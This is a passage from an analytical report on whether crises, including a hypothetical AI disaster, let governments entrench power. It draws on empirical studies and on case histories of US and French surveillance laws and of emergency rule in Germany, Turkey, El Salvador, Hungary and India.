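Of these shocks, terrorism is probably the closest to an AI disaster in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Bjørnskov and Voigt studied 79 countries and found that more attacks made a state of emergency more likely, and that governments generally became substantially more repressive once they had declared one. Leaders usually can't decide when terrorists will strike, which reduces the worry about their motives. They still decide whether to declare an emergency in response, so the second finding has the same weakness as Lührmann and Rooney's. Governments that declare emergencies may be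 the ones that would have used more force against suspects anyway.

Terrorist attacks do not happen at random. A government that tortures prisoners may provoke them, in which case the repression comes before the attacks. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. They took this to cast doubt on whether emergencies work, but it could also mean that governments declare and keep emergencies where they correctly expect more violence.

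Terrorism seems to harm some rights more than others. In a study of 111 countries between 1973 and 2002, the economists Axel Dreher, Martin Gassebner and Lars-H. Siemers (2010) found that it made governments somewhat more likely to kill, torture or imprison people for political reasons. They found no effect on a separate group of rights that includes free speech and political participation. This second group matters more to whether a government can entrench itself, since voters and journalists need those rights to remove it.

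Later work on the press is less reassuring. In *Is constitutionalized media freedom only window dressing?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that governments often curtail media freedom after terrorist attacks and that constitutional protection does not reduce this effect. Both results may be right, because Dreher and his colleagues used a broad index of rights, in which a loss of press freedom could be masked by rights that did not change. Jailing a few reporters may also do a lot of political damage without changing a country's score much.

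Most of this evidence concerns how governments expanded their powers, and much less of it covers whether they later gave them up. Yearly repression scores can show that police stopped torturing suspects three years after an attack, but the law that let officers hold those suspects without charge may still be in force. A later government could use that law without declaring an emergency. The scores can also stay high after a law has expired, because security officers keep their old habits. To measure how long emergency powers last, researchers would need a list of the powers adopted after each attack and the date each one ended, if it did.

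### Economic crises as a test of the ratchet

Economists have come closer to testing persistence, though for spending and regulation rather than coercive powers. In *And Yet It Grows*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2016) followed 68 countries with Western political institutions from 1975 to 2010. They examined how government size and market regulation changed after an economic crisis, and whether the changes depended on which party was in office.

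Bjørnskov and Rode expected ideology to matter because left-wing and right-wing governments see different solutions to the same recession. Their results largely matched this expectation. Left-wing governments increased spending and regulation more after a crisis, mainly through their own consumption and through transfers and subsidies. In the 2017 edition of *And Yet It Grows*, they added that severe crises pushed governments of every ideology towards more spending and regulation, though the tendency remained much stronger on the left.

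The important test of the ratchet is whether a government cuts crisis programmes inherited from its ideological opponents. A conservative government has strong ideological reasons to cut a socialist government's programmes, but Bjørnskov and Rode found no clear sign that such governments did so on average. They attributed this partly to lobbying and partly to what economists call a transitional gains trap, in which people make plans around a subsidy and lose out if it ends. For example, a farmer may pay more for land because it comes with a subsidy. Abolishing the subsidy later would leave her worse off than if it had never existed, so she will fight to keep it even if her farm no longer earns more than an ordinary one.

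Bjørnskov and Rode became less confident in this result over time. In 2016 they claimed clear evidence of ratchets in every area of policy. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, their 2019 journal article, extended the data to 69 countries and to 2015 and reported only "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent. They added that shrinking the public sector seems possible but does not clearly happen as an ideological reaction to earlier crisis policies. The 2019 finding is the better guide because it is based on more data and went through a journal's review.

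The test also has a logical gap. If right-wing governments do not cut crisis programmes more than left-wing governments do, the reason may be that neither cuts them, or that both cut them at about the same speed once growth returns. The 2017 edition allowed for something like the second possibility when it said that rollbacks seemed possible only during long periods of growth. A crisis measure that lasts until the next boom has not become permanent, even if it outlasts the recession by several years.

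Other research points in the opposite direction. *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, by Fidrmuc and Mayes, describes work in which crises tended to come before market-oriented reform, faster growth and, after a delay, changes in institutions. The economist Tommaso Nannicini and his co-authors give the usual explanation, that a crisis exposes problems a country can no longer ignore and makes people more willing to accept painful changes. A government that runs out of money may have to sell its state airline, for example. So an economic crisis can enlarge or shrink the state, depending on what voters and politicians blame for it.

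These studies have an advantage over Lührmann and Rooney's because few leaders cause a recession to gain power. But bad government can cause a recession, and the same government may also be inclined to regulate. The larger limitation is the outcome they measure, since the survival of a farm subsidy is poor evidence of how long a power to search private messages would last.

### Disasters that weaken rulers

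A crisis can create opportunities for the opposition as well as the government. The political scientists Vilde Lunnan Djuve and Knutsen described the fear in 2020 that leaders would use Covid to concentrate power in their own hands. But when the economy collapses, a leader has less money to pay soldiers and supporters, and citizens who have lost their incomes have less to lose by protesting.

The economists Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone tested this idea in a 2011 paper, *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*. They studied sub-Saharan African countries between 1980 and 2004, where many people depended on farming and dry years reduced national income. Rulers can't control the rain, so if democracy tends to improve after unusually dry years, a ruler's hidden plan cannot be the reason.

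In one study, the chance of a transition to democracy rose by about 1.3 percentage points after low rainfall temporarily cut national income by 1 per cent, a large effect for such a small shock. Attributing this effect to income assumes that drought did not affect politics in some other way, such as by moving people into cities where protest is easier. That assumption hardly matters to whether disasters entrench rulers, since a drought that starts a protest by either route has weakened the ruler.

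Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with data from 1950 to 2007 on 154 countries, both in Africa and elsewhere. They used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that governments had not caused. Faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run, and downturns caused by bad weather seemed especially important for the timing of democratic change.

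Voters can also punish leaders in countries that are already democratic. Alejandro Quiroz Flores and Alastair Smith found in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* that democratic leaders were more likely to lose office when a disaster killed many people, while the number of deaths had little effect on whether autocrats stayed in power. A democratic leader needs the support of millions of people, some of whom will have lost relatives and may blame the government for weak buildings or slow rescue teams. An autocrat mainly needs the support of generals and officials, who live in better buildings. If a survivable AI disaster follows the same pattern, presidents who face elections would be the most likely to lose power, which would make new emergency powers less likely to lead to entrenched rule.

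Storms in island countries produced the opposite result from droughts in Africa. Muhammad Habibur Rahman, Nejat Anbarci and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu found in *Storm Autocracies* that democracy tended to decline after severe storms. Their explanation is that people who have lost their homes need the government's help and will tolerate more repression in return. Storms hit islands often and governments cannot influence when they come, so the result cannot be explained by would-be autocrats choosing the timing.

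The difference may come from what people need from the government. A farmer in a drought has lost income and may have received nothing from the state, so he has little to lose by protesting. A family on an island after a cyclone needs food, tents and repairs to the power lines, and officials decide who gets them first. An AI attack that cut off electricity or corrupted bank records would probably be more like the cyclone at first, since only the government and a few large companies could restore service. If a long recession followed, the situation could become more like the drought.

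The type of government a country starts with also matters. Brückner and Ciccone's sample contained many autocracies, which had much room to become more democratic, whereas Lührmann and Rooney started with democracies. Both results could hold if disasters tend to unsettle whatever system is in place, weakening dictatorships and endangering elected governments.

Weather studies estimate the combined effect of all the ways a disaster changes politics, including through emergency powers, lost elections and protest. For the present question, this is in some ways a better comparison than Lührmann and Rooney's, because it is close to the difference between having a disaster and not having one. But the studies follow the results for years at most, and a drought gives a ruler little excuse to read people's messages. An AI disaster might do political damage both by reducing incomes and by giving the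 government a reason to monitor everyone who complains.

### The pandemic

Covid reduces the selection problem, because so many governments declared an emergency within a few months that a declaration is weak evidence of any one leader's intentions. But that also leaves fewer countries without a declaration for comparison, and some of those, such as India, took strong powers by decree anyway.

In April 2020 V-Dem published an assessment of where the pandemic might lead to democratic decline. Researchers checked whether each government's response violated standards for emergencies, for example by expanding executive power without a sunset clause and oversight, or by adopting discriminatory measures. The ratings also took account of whether the country had already been autocratizing, and put 48 countries at high risk. Including this history made sense for a warning, because a government with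 a record of weakening the courts is more likely to misuse a lockdown. But it made the ratings useless for testing whether emergencies cause decline, since countries already in decline got worse ratings partly for that reason.

V-Dem continued to record violations of democratic standards in 144 countries until June 2021. Governments with more violations did not report lower death rates, so the records did not support the idea that authoritarian measures saved lives. The reported rates may be unreliable, since a government that silences doctors can also underreport deaths. But if underreporting were common, it should have lowered the violators' reported rates, and those were still no lower than other governments' rates.

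Serious violations do not always involve a new law. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how police enforcing the lockdown in Angola killed at least seven people, most of them children. Such killings may stop when the lockdown ends, while a little-noticed change to a surveillance law may cause no immediate harm and last for decades. An index of violations gives far more weight to the killings, which is right for measuring abuse but can mislead anyone who wants to measure how long emergency measures last.

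V-Dem judged in its annual report for 2020 that the pandemic's direct effects on countries' level of democracy had been limited so far, although it warned about longer-term consequences. This is evidence against the view that a global emergency on its own sends democracies into authoritarian rule, but it covers only the first year, when parliaments in many countries had just approved measures that most of the public supported.

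*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of regulation in American states, comes closest to showing a ratchet during Covid. It found that restrictions related to the virus grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021, with most of the growth in states that leaned Democratic. But the virus was still killing large numbers of Americans in 2021, so data ending that year cannot show whether the restrictions outlasted the emergency.

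V-Dem's data on violations stop too early for the same reason. The World Health Organization ended its global health emergency in May 2023, so researchers have a sensible date from which to count the powers that remained. They would need to trace each measure to its repeal or expiry and check whether the legislature had moved it into ordinary law. Counting only the emergencies still in force would make governments look better than they were, because a minister can end a state of emergency and keep the tracking system under a public health act. Counting every surviving public health law as a failure would be just as wrong, since some simply let officials close a contaminated school.

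### Applying the results to an AI disaster

None of these studies includes an AI disaster, because none has yet happened on the scale considered here. Lührmann and Rooney's data end in 2016, when few governments had reason to think about emergency control over AI. Applying their 75 per cent estimate to an AI disaster means assuming that the average emergency in their sample is a good guide to one that differs in cause, size and the powers it would call for.

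The largest problem may be that most emergencies in the historical data were much smaller than an attack that killed a hundred thousand people. A government's response need not grow in proportion to the emergency. A small attack might lead to a few extra searches, while a very large one might lead parliament to suspend elections. The data include too few large cases to show at what size the response would change this way. If the effect grows sharply with size, the average effect understates the danger from a catastrophe and overstates it for an ordinary flood.

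The timing of an AI disaster would also be hard to treat as random. Terrorists might target a weak government, or a careless government might allow unsafe systems that later cause an accident. If democracy then declined, researchers would have to separate the effect of the disaster from that of the weakness that helped cause it. They could compare countries that were equally weak beforehand, but an attack on systems used around the world might leave no country unaffected.

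Individual democracies also differ from the average. Declines are less likely to begin where courts strongly constrain the executive and where democratic institutions have been strong in the past. If the yearly risk in such a country is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to only about 0.9 per cent. This estimate assumes that the courts keep constraining the government after the disaster and do not defer to it on every question about AI.

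## Case histories of surveillance powers after terrorist attacks

Public records show which powers the United States kept after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which France kept after those of 13 November 2015, and when the other powers ended, although parts of the American record stayed secret for years. The US Congress stopped the mass collection of telephone records in 2015 but kept renewing a power to collect foreigners' messages until June 2026. That law has lapsed, but the collection has continued.

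### Telephone records under the Patriot Act

Both American histories begin with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had long spied on Americans for their political views. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the government originally had to show a special court probable cause that a target was a foreign power or its agent before conducting electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. The court works in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

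In October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 215 of the act made business records much easier to obtain (Liu 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Until then, investigators could seek records from only four kinds of business, including car rental firms and storage companies, and they needed facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign agent. Section 215 covered "any tangible thing", and at first the government only had to say that it wanted the item for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Congress later required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant. Congress originally set the section to expire at the end of 2005 but extended it at least six times, eventually to 1 June 2015.

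The National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, although anyone reading the statute would have expected the government to ask for particular suspects' records. According to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), testimony to Congress by the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the collection began in late 2001 under secret orders that the president renewed every thirty to forty-five days. In May 2006 the surveillance court agreed that Section 215 authorised the collection, and it then renewed its approval about every ninety days.

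The records showed the numbers on each call, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search from a number if one of twenty-two designated officials found reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the first one, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had a hundred contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

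The oversight board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of call records. It found that the records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them. In its view, treating every call in the country as "relevant" deprived the word of any limiting effect. The companies had to hand over new records every day, but the statute covered records they already held. It also allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. But the board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the board had seen no evidence of bad faith, and that the breaches of the court's rules came from the programme's size and complexity.

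The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The surveillance court had approved the collection for seven years, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why it was lawful until that August, after the leak. The expiry dates had done little to protect anyone, because when Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, voters could read the law but could not tell from it what the government was doing.

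The board also found that in seven years the records had helped to identify only one terrorist suspect, whom the police would have found anyway (Perez, 2014). It could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Three of the board's five members backed the report's conclusions and two disagreed, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Such a programme could still have some value, for example by showing that a foreign plotter had no contacts in the country, but that is a modest benefit from collecting records of a whole population's calls.

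The collection continued for well over a year after this judgment. Common Dreams (2015) reported in February 2015 that the board still listed its recommendation to end the programme as "not implemented". A federal appeals court ruled against the programme that May, and Section 215 expired on 1 June because Congress could not agree on renewing it. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the section but ended bulk collection. Telephone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request those connected with a specific suspect's number. The NSA stopped using even this narrower system in 2019.

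Section 215 itself expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the two chambers never agreed on a text, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Liu reported a year later that Congress had still not renewed it. The government could still use the old power in investigations that had begun before the expiry date, or for offences that might have taken place before it. That exception covers fewer cases as the years pass. Congress had created the power within weeks of an attack, but ending it took a leak, a critical report, a court ruling and a deadlock in Congress. The bulk collection lasted nearly fourteen years.

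### Section 702, from secret programme to statute

After 11 September the NSA also secretly intercepted communications between the United States and other countries when it believed that one party belonged to a terrorist group. The George W. Bush administration thought FISA's procedures were too burdensome and did not use them. After newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, the administration asked the surveillance court to approve it. In January 2007 the court let the government decide which communications met the standard, but in May the court insisted on approving each target itself.

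The administration complained that case-by-case approval was creating an "intelligence gap". In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which would last 180 days, and in July 2008 it replaced the act with Section 702 of FISA. The court now approves the government's procedures for a year at a time, and the agencies choose individual targets. The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, and American telephone and internet companies must help collect their messages. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the American's messages go into the database too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

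The 2008 law also protected the companies that had helped with the secret programme. Customers had brought dozens of lawsuits claiming that the companies had broken privacy law by giving the government access. The law required courts to dismiss these cases if the attorney general certified that a company had acted on written assurances that the programme was lawful. A court dismissed most of them in 2009. The companies had arguably relied on the president's word in a national emergency, and bankrupting them for it would have been harsh. But the lawsuits were one of the few ways for judges to examine the programme in public, and protecting the companies gave them less reason to refuse doubtful requests in future.

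Congress has put an expiry date in every renewal of Section 702. It has usually amended the law at these renewals, sometimes restricting surveillance and sometimes expanding it. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and it required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans. It also let the agencies seek information on the international drug trade and required many more kinds of company to help them. These include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress, called the new range of companies "dizzying". A secret programme against terrorists had become a general intelligence system, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists its approved subjects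 as terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and narcotics.

A surveillance court opinion from April 2022 found that the FBI had improperly searched the database more than 278,000 times, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The searches covered people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The donor searches are the closest the American record comes to a government using an inherited system against its political opponents. But the targets came from both left and right, which suggests careless searching more than a plan to keep one party in office.

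The official count of FBI searches for Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The real fall may have been smaller. According to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, a court found in March 2025 that FBI agents had been using a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked. In a 2026 report, PCLOB called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and its privacy protections robust. That judgment carries less weight than the board's 2014 report on telephone records, because President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025.

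Politicians' views of Section 702 have sometimes depended on who would hold the power. In 2024, as a candidate, Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA". Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) records that in March 2026, as president, he asked for an eighteen-month renewal with no changes. An amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie.

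### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections helped to defeat both a five-year and an eighteen-month renewal, so Congress extended it for ten days. On 30 April Congress added another forty-five days, by 261 votes to 111 in the House, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Many Democrats who had supported the power did not trust him with it, and Democrats refused to support another extension. The House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section lapsed on 12 June, although no one in the dispute had claimed that foreign threats had receded.

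Collection continued after the lapse because Congress had included a transition clause when it created Section 702 in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Under that clause, any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. The surveillance court approves the government's procedures through yearly certifications, and it approved the latest ones on 17 March 2026. These last until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Until then, companies must still follow the agencies' instructions and remain protected from lawsuits.

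The surveillance court had already ruled on a similar clause. After the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an instruction issued under it, and the court ordered the company to comply. A company that refuses now could face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The ruling and the fines give the telephone carriers a strong reason to keep cooperating, although some had said they might stop if the law lapsed.

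This clause is much broader than the exception that survived Section 215, because it preserves a whole programme for months, while the older exception preserved only particular cases. Since a certification covers procedures and not named people, the agencies can probably still add targets. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the number of foreign communications collected. Such a clause is defensible because an accidental deadlock in Congress could otherwise cut off intelligence overnight. But it also lets a government that foresees a lapse obtain a new certification shortly beforehand and keep the power for most of another year.

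At the start of December 2026, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Democrats had won control of both chambers in the November midterms, and supporters of the section in both parties wanted to act before the new Congress began in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if renewal waits until then. A Republican senator proposed attaching renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who want a warrant rule would then have to vote against the whole bill to oppose renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*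 described the outcome as unsettled on 4 December.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after 17 March. Banner and Backbone quotes Goitein's view that merely applying for new certifications would extend the existing ones until the court rules. That would prevent a gap if Congress renewed the law late, but it is doubtful whether the government could use the same method if Congress never restored the law. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would return part of the system to the presidential authority under which it began in 2001.

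### France from 2015 to 2017

On the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. A week later the National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend the emergency for three months and update the law. Prefects, the government's representatives in each area, could order searches of homes without a judge's approval. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for part of each day. Officials could also ban gatherings and close meeting places.

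The police carried out more than 4,000 such searches over the two years, most of them in the first few months. Some of the targets had nothing to do with terrorism. The government put two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate conference that winter. France's highest administrative court allowed this because the law covered anyone who seemed to threaten public order, even if the threat was unrelated to the cause of the emergency. The courts set some limits. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that let the police copy data from computers during searches.

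On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency for another six months. After the attack, any president would have found it hard to give up the emergency powers without replacing them. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after six extensions. Two days earlier, Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, had signed a security law that kept modified versions of the main powers.

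| Power | Under the state of emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | A prefect could order a search | A prefect needs a judge's permission |
| Restricting a suspect's movements | The minister could confine someone at home for up to twelve hours a day | The minister can confine someone to an area no smaller than a municipality, for up to a year in total |
| Closing places of worship | Officials could close them as meeting places that threatened public order | Prefects can close them for up to six months for encouraging terrorism |
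| Purpose | Protecting security and public order | Preventing terrorism |

The new versions were clearly weaker, and under the 2017 law the government could not have confined the climate activists on the same grounds. But the government could now restrict people on suspicion alone, even when no state of emergency was in force. Parliament set these measures to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

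### How powers outlive an emergency

The powers in these cases survived in four ways: they were renewed, moved into ordinary law, reinterpreted in secret, or continued under authorisations that outlasted the statute. A single power can survive in several of these ways in turn. The interception programme began under secret presidential orders, moved into a temporary law and then a renewable one, and now depends on certifications that have outlasted that law.

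Of the four, renewal is the easiest to see and to stop, since opponents need only a deadlock. It works well for governments when each extension is short and somebody could be blamed for a lapse. Transfer into ordinary law takes a single majority vote and removes the need for renewal, but the debate can narrow the power, as it did in France. Secret reinterpretation is the most dangerous to democratic control, because legislators and voters cannot object to a use they do not know about. Leftover authorisations do less damage if they have fixed end dates, though they weaken the bargaining position of anyone who hoped that a lapse would force reform.

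The telephone records programme is hard to reconcile with Posner and Vermeule's view that governments adjust their powers to the threat. The government kept collecting records for years without good evidence that they helped, and continued for more than a year after its own oversight board had pointed out the lack of evidence. Section 702 fits their view better. Officials claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure comes from the agencies that want to keep the power, and it measures how often they use the information, not whether they could have obtained it with individual court orders. Even so, many critics of the section agree that it is useful and ask only that the FBI get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans.

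Elections and courts kept working in both countries. The American presidency changed party in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time the other party took control of the surveillance system. In France, Hollande did not seek a second term, and his party's candidate won about 6 per cent of the vote in 2017. American judges ruled against the government, although not always with much effect. In a recent case in Brooklyn, a federal judge found that the FBI had violated the constitution by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, but she still let prosecutors use the evidence.

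So the powers persisted without entrenching the people who held them. Neither country's experience shows how much the same databases would help a president who was prepared to ignore court orders or postpone an election. In the United States, voters may even have changed the future of the surveillance law. If Himes is right, the Congress they elected in November 2026 will demand a stricter version of Section 702, which is why the law's supporters wanted to renew it in December.

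## Case histories of wars, pandemics and emergencies that ended democracy

In the United States and France, surveillance powers outlasted the emergency, but voters could still remove the people who held them. Leaders in Germany in 1933 and Turkey after 2016 used emergency rule to make themselves much harder to remove. Leaders in India and South Korea tried to do the same but lost office. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they aren't a representative sample and can't show how often an emergency ends a democracy. But they do show who could have stopped each leader and what those people did.

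### Germany in 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a coalition cabinet with only two other Nazis. On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag, the German parliament building. Police arrested a Dutch communist at the scene, and the government announced that a communist uprising had begun. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, using his emergency powers under Article 48 of the constitution. It suspended freedom of speech, assembly and association, and the privacy of post and telephone, "until further notice". The police could now hold people indefinitely without going to a judge, and the national government could take over the powers of the German states.

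As a safeguard, Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel any emergency decree by majority vote. But Hindenburg had already dissolved the Reichstag for an election on 5 March. The Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote and, with their nationalist allies, a narrow majority of seats. By the time the new Reichstag met, the communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. On 23 March, with storm troopers in and around the building, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against. The act let the cabinet make laws on its own, even laws that broke the constitution. The Catholic Centre Party, whose support helped Hitler reach the two-thirds majority he needed, accepted his assurances about the churches and the courts.

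The Enabling Act had a sunset clause set for April 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained only deputies from the Nazi list, who renewed the act that year and again in 1939. The fire decree stayed in force until Germany's defeat in 1945.

Hitler was moving towards dictatorship before the Reichstag fire. A decree of 4 February already allowed the government to ban newspapers and meetings. Five days before the fire, Hermann Göring, who controlled the police in Prussia, began enrolling some 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them storm troopers. Germans had also grown used to rule by decree. In 1932 the president issued about sixty emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. So the fire may have raised the chance of dictatorship less than the sequence of events suggests. But it let Hitler arrest thousands of opponents in the week before an election, and it gave conservatives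 who disliked him a reason to go along with him.

### Turkey and El Salvador

On 15 July 2016 part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, bombing parliament and killing about 250 people. Five days later he declared a state of emergency, which his party's majority in parliament approved and then extended seven times. The government used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees, many of them named in published lists. It also removed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had no power to review the decrees.

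The Israel Democracy Institute calls Turkey's state of emergency pivotal, though it says the pressure on judges and journalists began years earlier. During the emergency, the government closed media outlets and removed elected local officials, mostly in Kurdish areas. In April 2017, while opponents were in jail and public meetings were restricted, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that moved much of parliament's power to the president. When the emergency lapsed in July 2018, President Erdoğan no longer needed it, because the amended constitution let him issue decrees in ordinary times. Parliament also kept several of the emergency powers in ordinary law, at first for three years.

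In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele had removed the main checks on his power before the emergency began. In May 2021 his party, which held two-thirds of the seats in the assembly, dismissed the attorney general and the judges who decided constitutional cases. The new judges soon ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid. In March 2022, after gangs murdered 62 people in one day, the assembly suspended the right to a lawyer and the privacy of communications for thirty days. It had renewed the measure more than forty times by the end of 2025. Police and soldiers arrested over 85,000 people, more than 1 percent of the population.

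El Salvador's official murder rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 18 in 2021, before the emergency, and was about 2 by 2024. Most voters were grateful, and Bukele won re-election in 2024 with roughly 85 per cent of the vote. In 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits. A leader who ends a terrifying danger may not need to suppress many voters to stay in power, but those voters can no longer count on an independent court to protect them if they change their minds.

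### Hungary before and after its 2026 election

In March 2020, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary responded to Covid by declaring a "state of danger", which allowed ministers to override acts of parliament by decree. It lifted the measure that June, restored it in November, and in 2022 gave the war in Ukraine as a new reason for it. As Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) points out, Orbán then governed under emergency rule for essentially a whole four-year term.

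Many of the decrees had little to do with a virus or a war. One stopped banks from removing cash machines. Another gave the justice minister access to police and secret service files on a human trafficking case, according to Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025). In February 2026 the government used a decree to end court cases over a "solidarity contribution" that local councils had to pay to the state, including one involving Budapest. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) says that the councils could no longer go to court over the payments. Parliament had to authorise the government to override laws, but this was hardly a check, since Orbán's party, Fidesz, held two-thirds of the seats. The Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures in 2025 and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal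 grounds and dropped fifteen because the government had already repealed the rule.

Parliament extended the state of danger to cover the April 2026 election, but Orbán lost after sixteen years in power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority under an electoral system that Fidesz had redesigned to favour the largest party. The state of danger ended on 14 May. The government had by then issued more than 170 decrees related to the war in Ukraine, according to *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

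Magyar had asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger slightly, until 31 May, because his party counted at least 160 decrees that would become invalid overnight when it ended, and he wanted the new parliament to have time to replace them properly. The government refused, so at its first sitting the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law, including a pause on farmers' loan payments, a cap on fuel prices and a limit on shops' profit margins. These measures are not entrenchment, because they don't stop the government's opponents from winning elections. But they show how a government that sincerely wants to end emergency rule can still keep much of what its predecessor did because people and businesses have come to depend on it.

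Hungary also has a separate emergency over migration, which has covered the whole country since March 2016. It suspends parts of the asylum law, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Overview of the main changes since the previous report update* (2026) describes the emergency as a pretext for departing from European Union rules. Magyar's government extended it to 31 December 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) found that the conditions that could justify it no longer existed. The change of government ended the emergency that had helped Orbán bypass parliament and the courts, but not this one, which mainly affects foreigners, who cannot vote.

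Orbán's appointees were harder to remove than Orbán himself. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* lists officials Magyar told to resign, including the president (whose term runs to 2029), the prosecutor general and Fidesz-linked judges on the Constitutional Court. In June the new majority cut short the terms of the media regulators. It also temporarily raised the number of bills it could pass by the fastest procedure from four to ten every six months. These steps may be necessary to undo sixteen years of partisan appointments, but a party with worse intentions and the same majority could take them too.

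### India's Emergency, 1975 to 1977

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to parliament. The opposition demanded her resignation and planned mass protests. Late on 25 June she had the president declare an emergency on grounds of "internal disturbance", and told her cabinet the next morning. Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and officials cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi. Over the next 21 months the government held more than 100,000 people without trial and sterilised millions, many under pressure or by force.

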